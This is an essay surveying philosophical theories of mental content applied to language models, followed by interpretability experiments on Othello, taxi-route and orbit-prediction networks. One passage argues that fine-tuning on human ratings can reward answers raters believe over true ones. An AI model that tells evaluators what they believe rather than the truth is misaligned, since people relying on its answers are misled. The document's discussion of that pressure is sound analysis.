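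Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, grants that the chain exists but denies that it is the right kind. When a fly leaves a frog's field of view, the frog's detector stops firing. Nothing similar connects a model to fire or cows. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" and "heavy" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them and everything weighs less. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

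The example shows that the model doesn't keep up with its surroundings, but not that its states have no content. Someone who fell asleep on Earth and woke up on Mars might also suggest a walk, and we would say she had a false belief about what was outside. Most of Anna's beliefs about ancient Rome don't vary with her surroundings either. So Cojocariu's distinction is a stronger objection to treating the model's states as perceptions than to treating them as something like memories of what others have reported.

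Another proposal explains reference through the community instead of the individual speaker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. Models trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in a similar way. This would explain what a model's words refer to, but it wouldn't by itself explain the content of the states that produce them. One could also object that a model only copies the community and doesn't belong to it.

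### Whether training gives inner states functions

Teleosemanticists already count learning as a kind of selection, so the absence of evolution needn't matter. *The Concept of Representation in ML* takes this view of language models and relies on Shea's theory, in which functions can come from learning. Iwan Williams (2025) applies this to training in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

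He finds that the two stages of training select for different things. Pre-training favours probable words, so it doesn't select against a false continuation of a sentence if that continuation is common. In fine-tuning, developers may ask raters to judge how honest and helpful a response is. They then train a second network to predict the ratings, and use its scores to adjust the model. This process can eliminate a response because it is false.

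Williams illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard yet. The model still answers "Warsaw". This answer is a success if the model's task is to predict what people would write, but a mistake if its task is to name the capital.

The raters' false beliefs complicate this. Suppose raters have true beliefs about 950 of 1,000 questions and false beliefs about the other 50, and reward only the answers they believe. A model that always gave the true answer would earn 950 rewards, while one that always gave the answer the raters believe would earn 1,000. Training would then favour agreement with the raters over truth. Cojocariu similarly writes that fine-tuning "selects for text that satisfies grounded evaluators".

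A teleosemanticist can reply that truth also helps to explain the 950 rewards, since the raters believe those answers partly because they are true. But this reply faces Neander's problem with the antelopes. The truth of an answer, the raters' belief in it and their approval are steps in one causal chain, and we need a rule for choosing among them. If every reward depended on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs, there would be less reason to choose the raters' belief.

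Cojocariu also argues that the standard of success isn't the model's own. A frog that represents flies goes hungry when it misses them, so it suffers from its own mistakes. In fine-tuning, the raters are the ones in contact with the world, and the model receives only a score. On this view, the functions come from the designers and the people they employ, and any content the model has is derived.

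Fodor raised a related objection to Dretske's account of learning, that correction by a teacher depends on what the teacher intends. We can't start from the raters' judgments if we want to explain where all content comes from, but we can mention people who already have thoughts if we only want to explain how content arises in one system. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to control sheep, and it doesn't follow that a sheepdog's perceptions of sheep have only derived content. A human purpose can be part of a state's history without anyone having to interpret the state.

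The vending machine suggests a way to tell the two views apart. Moving it to Panama changed what counted as a mistake, but not its history. Suppose a company decides that a chatbot trained to answer questions truthfully will now only write fairy tales. If designers give the chatbot's states their functions, the content of those states may change as soon as the company decides this. If training gives them their functions, the content stays the same until further training changes it. The second view seems more plausible for states that developers didn't plan and may not know about.

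The theory may also give content to too many things. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks how their case differs from that of a simple controller, which engineers also tune until it works. Someone who accepts their theory could say that an oven's controller represents temperature, though very modestly. Those who find this too generous need a stricter test. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that John Krakauer and William Ramsey have one for the brain: whether a state is a representation should depend on how higher-level computations use it.

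It is also unclear whether fine-tuning changes the internal states whose content is in question. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that it mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language largely unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a state may acquire a function without changing, if it survives fine-tuning *because* it helps to produce true answers. This is a good answer if fine-tuning would otherwise have weakened the state, but not if the adjustments never affected that part of the network, since the state's role in producing true answers would not then explain its survival.

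So it matters whether pre-training could be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that it sometimes is. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may come to keep track of the pieces, and training would then preserve the states that do this. The argument is strongest for games, because the position determines which moves are legal. It is weaker for text about elections, because what people write depends on much besides the elections themselves.

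The contents might also be unlike ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system with such a strange history may divide the world in ways that match no human concept. The content "what the raters would accept as the capital" may be a mild example.

### Role without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, and that a model can have it without a connection to things outside the model. On their view, we therefore have to examine how a model's states are related to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because we can't tell from its design, its training text or the task it learned.

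Nobody perceives justice or a prime number, and people learn much about such things from how the words for them are connected. Text is full of these connections, which supports the view that a model could acquire content from text. Millière and Buckner report that language models produce sentences absent from their training text, so a model that has learned these connections also differs from Block's lookup machine, which only retrieves stored replies.

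But this theory has the same difficulty with a model as with Anna, whose inferences don't settle which animal she calls "Felix". In a 2020 argument, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on desert islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replaces one of the speakers. It may produce a suitable reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal with the fruit. The relations among the signals don't seem to make any of them about coconuts.

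Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference isn't all there is to meaning. That is plausible, and Block's narrow content is a precedent. On this reply, a model's states could play the role of beliefs about coconuts without having truth conditions that involve coconuts. Chalmers relies on perception and a few simple concepts to connect other concepts with the world, so his solution isn't available, at least in its usual form, to a model trained only on text.

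Harman's longer roles might help connect a chatbot's states to the world. If a cook asks a chatbot whether to add salt and follows its advice, the role of the chatbot's state extends through her actions to the soup. But her own understanding of "salt" supplies part of that connection, so it would be hard to show that the state has more than derived content.

### Structure that a model exploits

Researchers have found that relations among a model's vectors can match relations among the things its words stand for. Williams agrees with Shea that a match isn't enough for the model to represent those things, because it could be a coincidence or a by-product of another match. For example, people use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that partly reflect how the colours are related, so a model that copied only those patterns would also have an inner structure that matched the colours.

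He therefore asks two questions about any match:

- *Causal sensitivity*: does a relation among the model's inner states affect what the model does next?
- *Success relevance*: does the model succeed because this relation matches a relation in the world?

The first question, like Shea's first condition, excludes relations that nothing in the system responds to. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, thinks many current models have the machinery to respond to relations between vectors. Their *attention heads* compare the vectors for different words. Roughly, a head adjusts two vectors, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. For the short vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), this gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. For (2, 1) and (−1, 2), it gives 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The result affects how much information passes from one word to the other, so the relation between the two vectors affects later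 processing. Older networks that compressed a whole text into a single vector had no such operation. Williams adds that we still have to check each relation separately, because a model might be sensitive to some and not others.

The second question is harder to answer for a model that handles only text, because its success might depend only on how people write about Poland. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict words could still use the real structure. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's true capital and then replace it with a mistake that the writer would be likely to make.

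He proposes testing models on cases where the facts differ from the most common word pairings. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but people may mention Australia more often with Sydney. An experimenter could adjust a model's vectors to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the most common pairings. If the first adjustment improves performance more, the model was probably exploiting the match between its vectors and the world. Performance should be judged by what the model was trained to do, which is to predict probable words if it has only had pre-training, and to give true answers if people fine-tuned it for truth.

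The test seems good, and it makes the question partly empirical. But it compares only the candidates that experimenters think of. The true capitals and the capitals that well-informed people write about are the same places, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. Williams would need to appeal to the training history again to say which explains success.

Some researchers hope to support a stronger conclusion by comparing models with each other. Large models trained on different data sometimes develop similar inner structures, and according to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", this is because they are all approaching the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that the measure used compares only which inputs each model treats as similar. A match on this measure doesn't determine what any of the models' states represents, just as two identical arrangements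 of dots could be maps of different towns.

Cojocariu goes further and denies that even a match with the right causes is enough. He thinks nobody would say that a photograph of a cat refers to the cat, although it preserves the cat's shape and the cat helped to produce it. This isn't persuasive, because Stampe's photograph is of Judy and not her twin precisely because Judy helped to produce it. Cojocariu also compares a model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the terrain. Such a map may be less reliable, but it is still a map of the terrain, and a mistake in it can still get a traveller lost.

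### What a belief could serve

Ramsey's formula and success semantics require a belief to be useful for some end, and pre-training doesn't obviously give a model one. The algorithm rewards good predictions, but once training is over, bad predictions have no consequences for the model. Like the bird that is immune to the caterpillars' poison, it has nothing to gain from being right. By Ramsey's test it therefore has no beliefs, unless we count usefulness to the people who consult it.

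Millière and Buckner call it the *redescription fallacy* to argue that a language model only predicts words and so can't have any other goal. The argument ignores fine-tuning, and it treats the measure that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured eyes because they helped animals to reproduce, but eyes are still for seeing. Rejecting the argument doesn't show that a model has any goals.

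A model that can use tools is a better candidate. Suppose an assistant built around a language model can send emails and set alarms. Its inner state S leads it to send an email telling a friend to be on the platform by four, and to set an alarm that gives its user time to catch the same train. The email works only if the friend reads it, and the alarm works only if the user hears it, but both actions succeed only if the train leaves at four. By Whyte's method, this shared condition is S's truth condition.

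But the desires in this calculation are the user's, so S's content might be derived in the same way as an alarm clock's. We could avoid this by saying that training gave the assistant the function of carrying out instructions. Papineau's later theory would allow this even if the assistant has no desires, because it makes content depend on the function of the whole system. The question about goals then becomes the question about functions again. Ramsey's formula and teleosemantics may give different answers, because only the formula requires that something be useful to the system now.

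Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for content. Attaching a language model to a robot, so that it turns instructions into commands for a separate controller, doesn't make the model's words refer to anything new. They are more impressed by recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of the robot's position and movements. Some of such a system's states persist because they help it act on objects successfully. That makes the system much closer to the frog than a model that only predicts text, and it answers the objection that a model's training never involves the world directly.

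Cojocariu thinks that adding a camera still doesn't provide grounding, because grounding requires a history of encounters that the organism experiences and cares about. But if grounding requires experience, teleosemantics is also wrong about the frog, unless frogs have experiences. His view is therefore more a different theory than an objection to applying teleosemantics to machines.

Tools also make it unclear which system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to a planning component, or to the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools over time. In the train example, no single part sends the email and sets the alarm, so if success fixes the content of S, the relevant system is probably the whole assistant.

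To count as an agent, that system would have to meet a further requirement. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Shea now argues that an agent's representations must be somewhat coherent and that the agent needs a mechanism to keep them so. Millière and Buckner note that rewording a task slightly can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that its states don't always work together. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton weren't coherent either, but he corrected them when he noticed. The assistant could therefore still meet this requirement despite such conflicts if it has some way of correcting them.

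In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also separate representations from dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. Meeting those conditions wouldn't by itself show that a model has beliefs and desires, since a state can represent something without being part of an agent.

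### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what language models produce has no meaning. They reason that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

To support the claim about intentions, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see that. Her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her remark true. But they think most people would say she spoke falsely. If so, her intention fixed the meaning, even though every clue available to her listeners suggested that she meant the cricket bat.

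Other words depend on intentions in less obvious ways. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if the comparison is with people in general. Even a word with one meaning in each dialect needs an intention to settle which dialect the speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. Intentions have limits, since Sita can't expect Canadians to understand her if she means the car. But without any intention, they argue, a string of letters has countless possible interpretations and nothing determines which is correct.

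They also consider the reply that a model can defer to other speakers. Sita may defer if she overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant. Her report then gets its meaning from the speaker's intention. But this seems to be a rare use of an ambiguous word, and it requires an earlier speaker with a definite intention. There may be no such speaker when a model produces a new sentence.

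This argument is strong against the view that a model's sentences have meaning simply because they are English, but weaker against the view that a model's inner states have content. As Schüle explains, current models represent a word differently in different contexts, such as "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". A similar difference could settle which kind of bat a sentence is about, if the inner states have content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that such a state isn't an intention. But Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute one of their reasons for denying that models have intentions, which is that text gives models no information about the things words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other reason is the way models process information. To support it, they would have to show what an intention requires that no such network could provide.

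Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. We can likewise learn someone's age from the rings of a tree planted when they were born, though the tree doesn't mean anything by them. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, compares talking to a chatbot to taking part in a fiction that our own imagination helps to sustain. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes the middle position that models function as participants in linguistic practice but fall short of being responsible speakers. For example, a chatbot can produce the words of a promise, and the user may plan around them, but there may be nobody who has undertaken to keep it.

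### Whether the theories already assume a representer

*The Vector Grounding Problem* applies theories developed for animals to language models. This makes the objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* more pressing, because philosophers could assume that animals represent things but can't assume that language models do.

The paper distinguishes representation, in the sense that matters here, from *statistical encoding*, in which a state compresses patterns in data. A model's vectors clearly do the latter. To represent in the stronger sense, a state must have three features:

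- It stands for something.
- The system uses it in a way that depends on what it stands for, and not just on its position among other states.
- It can be wrong, and its being wrong is a failure for the system itself and not only in the eyes of an observer.

This seriously challenges arguments that begin with training. An algorithm can make vectors encode patterns more accurately without making the model use any vector *as* standing for a cow. According to the paper, Dretske's account of learning has a similar gap, because a state can acquire the function of indicating something only in a system that already has the right organisation. More training or a larger model wouldn't close the gap, because the result would only be a more complicated statistical encoding.

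However, the second feature is hard to test. Every physical system, including a brain, responds to the physical properties of its states. If a brain's use of a state depends on content only because the match between the state and the world explains the brain's success, then Williams's test could find the same dependence in a model. If the feature requires more than that, we need to know what a frog does that would meet the requirement.

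The third feature seems to favour animals. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets will starve, whereas a false answer doesn't change a trained model. But the frog needn't detect its mistake, so its failure must consist either in what happens to it or in its parts not doing what they are for. A model can fail in the second way if training gives its parts functions. It might also detect some of its mistakes. Sprevak and Fallon report Patrick Butlin's view that there is some, though not conclusive, evidence that language models represent their own representations. A model that did so could represent its answer as doubtful and correct it without anyone pointing out the mistake.

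## Experiments on internal maps in neural networks

Williams proposed altering a language model's vectors to see whether its performance improves. Researchers have run similar experiments on smaller networks trained on a board game, taxi routes or planetary orbits. Here they know exactly what an accurate map would contain, so they can check whether the network has one and whether it uses it to produce its outputs.

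### Reading a state and changing it

To find out what information a network contains, researchers train a second, simpler program called a *probe*. Suppose a network has learned to continue lists of moves in a board game. Researchers give it many lists and record the numbers its units produce after each one, and what was on a certain square at that point. They train the probe to predict what is on the square from the numbers, then test it on new games. A *linear* probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A *nonlinear* probe is itself a small network.

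A successful probe shows that what is on the square can be worked out from the network's state, but the network may never work it out. Sunburn carries information about ultraviolet light in the same way. Also, because the moves determine the board, a powerful enough probe could itself reconstruct the board from a network that had stored only the moves.

To test whether a network uses an internal state, researchers change the state and see what happens. They might alter the numbers so that the probe's output changes from a black disc to a white one, let the network continue, and check whether its next prediction fits the altered board. If it does, later stages of the network use the state much as the probe decodes it. Shea's hypothesis about the rat needs a similar test, which is difficult in a living brain, whereas researchers can set every number in an artificial network.

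### Othello

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained networks to continue lists of moves. The networks received only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

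After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and trained a network only on games that began with the other three. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised the games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rates they found at any stage of processing.

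| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row shows why reading a state isn't enough. A probe can read about three quarters of the squares correctly from an untrained network, although that network hardly ever predicts a legal move. Many squares are empty, which makes them easy to guess, and even random connections preserve some information about the moves.

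To test whether the trained network used its internal board, Li and colleagues changed one square in each of 2,000 test cases. They took as many of the network's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards, and changing its inner state to match those boards reduced the average to 0.12. In the half of the cases that used boards no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned separately how to respond to each of these boards, because none of them had appeared in its training.

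This makes the network unlike Block's conversation machine, in which a belief's effects are spread across a vast number of stored replies. In the network, a change to one square affects the predictions that depend on it, as we would expect from Armstrong's account of inner maps.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained that the linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. The network instead records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move.

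| Whose turn? | Whose disc? | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| black's | the player's | black |
| black's | the opponent's | white |
| white's | the player's | white |
| white's | the opponent's | black |

Neither a disc's owner nor whose turn it is gives, on its own, any information about the disc's colour. A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, so it can't get the colour right for all four combinations of owner and turn. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the owner instead, the probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. The researchers could then change how the network represented a square by adding a single vector to the network's state at each stage. The network made an average of 0.10 errors with this change, against 2.72 without it.

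The result also bears on Egan's view that scientists choose a gloss for convenience. We can describe the board by colour or by owner, but whether a move is legal depends on ownership. If the correspondences a system exploits fix content, the state represents ownership, because the later stages respond to who owns the discs.

The network seems to use a short cut as well as the board, however. From about halfway through a game, it often found the right moves at an earlier stage than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. A short cut might work late in the game because most empty squares may then be legal moves. But changing the board in late positions still changed the predictions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

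*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model trained on Othello. It reports up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' inner features to the board without labelled examples, and finds that the models learned very similar features. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to one network, though models with similar features may not use them in the same way.

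### A taxi in Manhattan

A network can also give good directions even when its internal map seems very inaccurate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a start and a destination, followed by turns such as "N" or "SW". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks.

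The networks did very well on the usual tests. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

But Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a map. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows and seven columns, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

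They therefore compared pairs of rides that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Both rides in a pair have the same legal continuations, so the network should allow the same continuations for both. A perfect network would score 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes only 0.10.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate, they recovered a map much closer to the real one.

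Finally, they forced detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". This seems fair for the network trained on shortest routes, which could hardly handle a single surprise, but less clearly so for the other network, which handled many.

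Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could read the current intersection from the network's internal state correctly 99.7% of the time. To test whether the network used this map, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. They then changed the network's state as if the taxi had jumped from one intersection to the other. In 200 test cases, the network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they used the vector of a random intersection instead.

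They found evidence that the network represented streets as well as intersections. When they put the network into the state for one intersection and gave it a legal move, the state for the correct next intersection increased the most in 77% of the cases they tested.

The network also has a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination, which the researchers call a *goal compass*. When they set the compass to a direction, the taxi went roughly that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. In Ramsey's terms, the researchers could damage the steering without changing the map.

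If the map is accurate, something else must explain the bad directions. The network has to fit vectors for more than 4,500 intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions, so the vectors overlap. Suppose intersections A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). We measure how strongly a state indicates an intersection by multiplying the matching entries of the state and the intersection's vector, then adding the products.

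| Signal for A | Noise | State | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 3) | (10, 3) | 10 | 8.4 |
| (5, 0) | (0, 3) | (5, 3) | 5 | 5.4 |

In the second row the taxi is still at A, but the signal has weakened and the same noise makes B look more likely. The network may then choose a move that is legal at B and illegal at A. In Cummins's terms, the target is the taxi's real position, A, and the content is B.

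The network tends to lose track of its position on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are rare in training. Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position therefore explains part of the network's trouble with detours, though it still failed on many after the correction.

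They also examined 146 pairs of rides like those in the earlier study's comparison. The network had placed both rides at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the comparison. A network can therefore fail this behavioural test without confusing the two positions.

In the network trained on shortest routes, they could read only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk network. The earlier study's probe had identified the shortest-route network's current intersection 91% of the time overall, so what a probe finds also depends on how researchers build and score it. But the network's failure on detours suggests that it found good routes without much of a map.

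### Ellipses or forces?

Success on one task may also not show which structure a network uses. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, while Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, and the researchers asked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics.

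The researchers trained the network further on a few examples to predict forces, to see how it would generalise. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions implied a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance made no difference. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law every time.

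The researchers vary the task here much as we varied Anna's desires to find the content of her belief about the fridge. But further training also changes the network, so its state may not stay fixed. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this worry in its subtitle, which says that "invasive adaptation" corrupts a model's physics. A failure on the new task may therefore mean either that the original network had no grasp of forces or that the extra training damaged or bypassed that grasp.

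In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, and even after training it had only a rough map of space.

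Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions each network could use. The table shows how accurately a linear probe could read each quantity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Size and shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
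| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They conclude that the first network fits ellipses, as Kepler did, and the second calculates forces, as Newton did. The first also made better long-range predictions, so predicting well doesn't show that a network calculates forces.

This evidence comes only from probes, which could read the force from the network's state even if the network doesn't use it. If no force acted on a planet, it would move the same distance in the same direction in the next step as in the last one. The gap between where that would put the planet and where it actually goes is roughly proportional to the force. A probe that can recover the last two positions and the predicted next one could therefore calculate the force, however the network made its prediction. To show that the network uses forces, researchers would have to change the state that encodes the force and check that the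 predicted position changes accordingly.

The 2025 study found a similar pattern in Othello. After a little further training on new tasks, networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Although this suggests that networks learn only as much of the board as they need, grouping by legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed map. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves, and it still distinguishes nearly all of them. A network may use its map for the task it learned first without relying on it for a new one.

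### Maps in large language models

Large language models are harder to test because nobody can list everything an accurate map of their subject matter would contain. Still, Williams describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's internal states. Activity along certain directions followed the order of the events.

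False discoveries are also easier to make in larger models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports a 2026 result that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activity and any given property. When the researchers corrected for this, many apparent similarities between the internal structures of different models disappeared.

A network's internal representation may match the world without the network using it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can form representations from the text they are given and then fail to use them when needed. The taxi network's intersection vectors encode latitude and longitude very accurately, but nobody has shown that the network uses those coordinates to navigate.

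Researchers also edit the inner states of language models. If an edit makes a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the edited state affects the answer, but a stored sentence could do the same. If the state is part of a map, the edit should also change the model's directions to the tower from Naples and its list of nearby sights. The Othello experiments are convincing because the researchers checked the full set of legal moves after each edit.

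Behavioural tests have given mixed results. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave different answers about what could be said next, and scored 0.21 out of 1. Today's models are much stronger, so the score may no longer be typical. The taxi case also shows that we can't tell from such a score what is inside a model.

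### When to call it a representation or a belief

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding suggested three conditions for saying that a network's state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The table applies these conditions to the Othello network trained on random games and the taxi network trained on random walks.

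| Condition | Othello | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Information | probes read almost every square | researchers can read almost every position |
| Use | changing a square changes the predicted moves to suit | changing the position usually changes the next move to suit |
| Possible error | after an edit, the network acts on a board that doesn't match the game | the network sometimes loses its place without any edit |

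Both networks seem to pass. The taxi network is the better example of error, because it makes mistakes in ordinary operation and the researchers can explain and partly correct them. The orbit network with two past positions has so far passed only the first test.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a higher standard, with four criteria for states that resemble beliefs. Roughly, such states should mostly be right on questions we expect the model to answer correctly (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and guide what the model does (use). The two networks again do well on accuracy and use.

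Coherence is harder to judge. A probe for an Othello square has to divide its confidence between three options, so it can't classify a square as both empty and occupied, whether or not the network's own representation is coherent. The taxi network offers a better test, because the successive positions it represents should fit the taxi's moves. They usually do, but sometimes the network represents the taxi at two intersections at once, which is incoherent and makes an illegal move more likely.

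The uniformity criterion doesn't really apply to either network, because each deals with only one subject. Herrmann and Levinstein designed their criteria for language models, which handle statements about many subjects. It therefore seems reasonable to say that one network represents a board and the other a street plan, and to leave open whether either believes anything.

### Which theories the results support

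A successful probe on its own supports at most a causal or informational theory, and the Othello network fits even those awkwardly. It learned from random games generated by a computer program, so no physical board caused the moves. Its states carry information about the board because they carry information about the moves.

The interventions fit functional-role theories and Shea's theory better. Changing a network's internal state has the effects that a different board or position should have, and in both cases the match between inner and outer structure helps explain the network's success. Beckmann and colleagues cite Shea and Williams in claiming that the taxi network exploits its map. The orbit studies mainly support a point about success semantics, that one kind of success can leave a state's content undecided.

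None of these experiments can reveal a state's history of selection, which teleosemantic theories use to determine its content. If a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of the taxi network, a digital Swampman, every probe and intervention would give the same results on the copy as on the original.

Researchers can investigate a network's history more easily than a frog's, because they can keep records of training and repeat it with changes. In one training run, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network learned which moves were legal, and the direction of its goal, before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Training on random walks also produced a much better map than training on shortest routes. These comparisons, between networks at different times or with different training, are evidence about why the map developed.

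As with dots on paper, the network's inner structure can't show that the map is of Manhattan and not of another city with the same street plan. To settle that, we would have to look at where the network's routes came from or what people use the network for.
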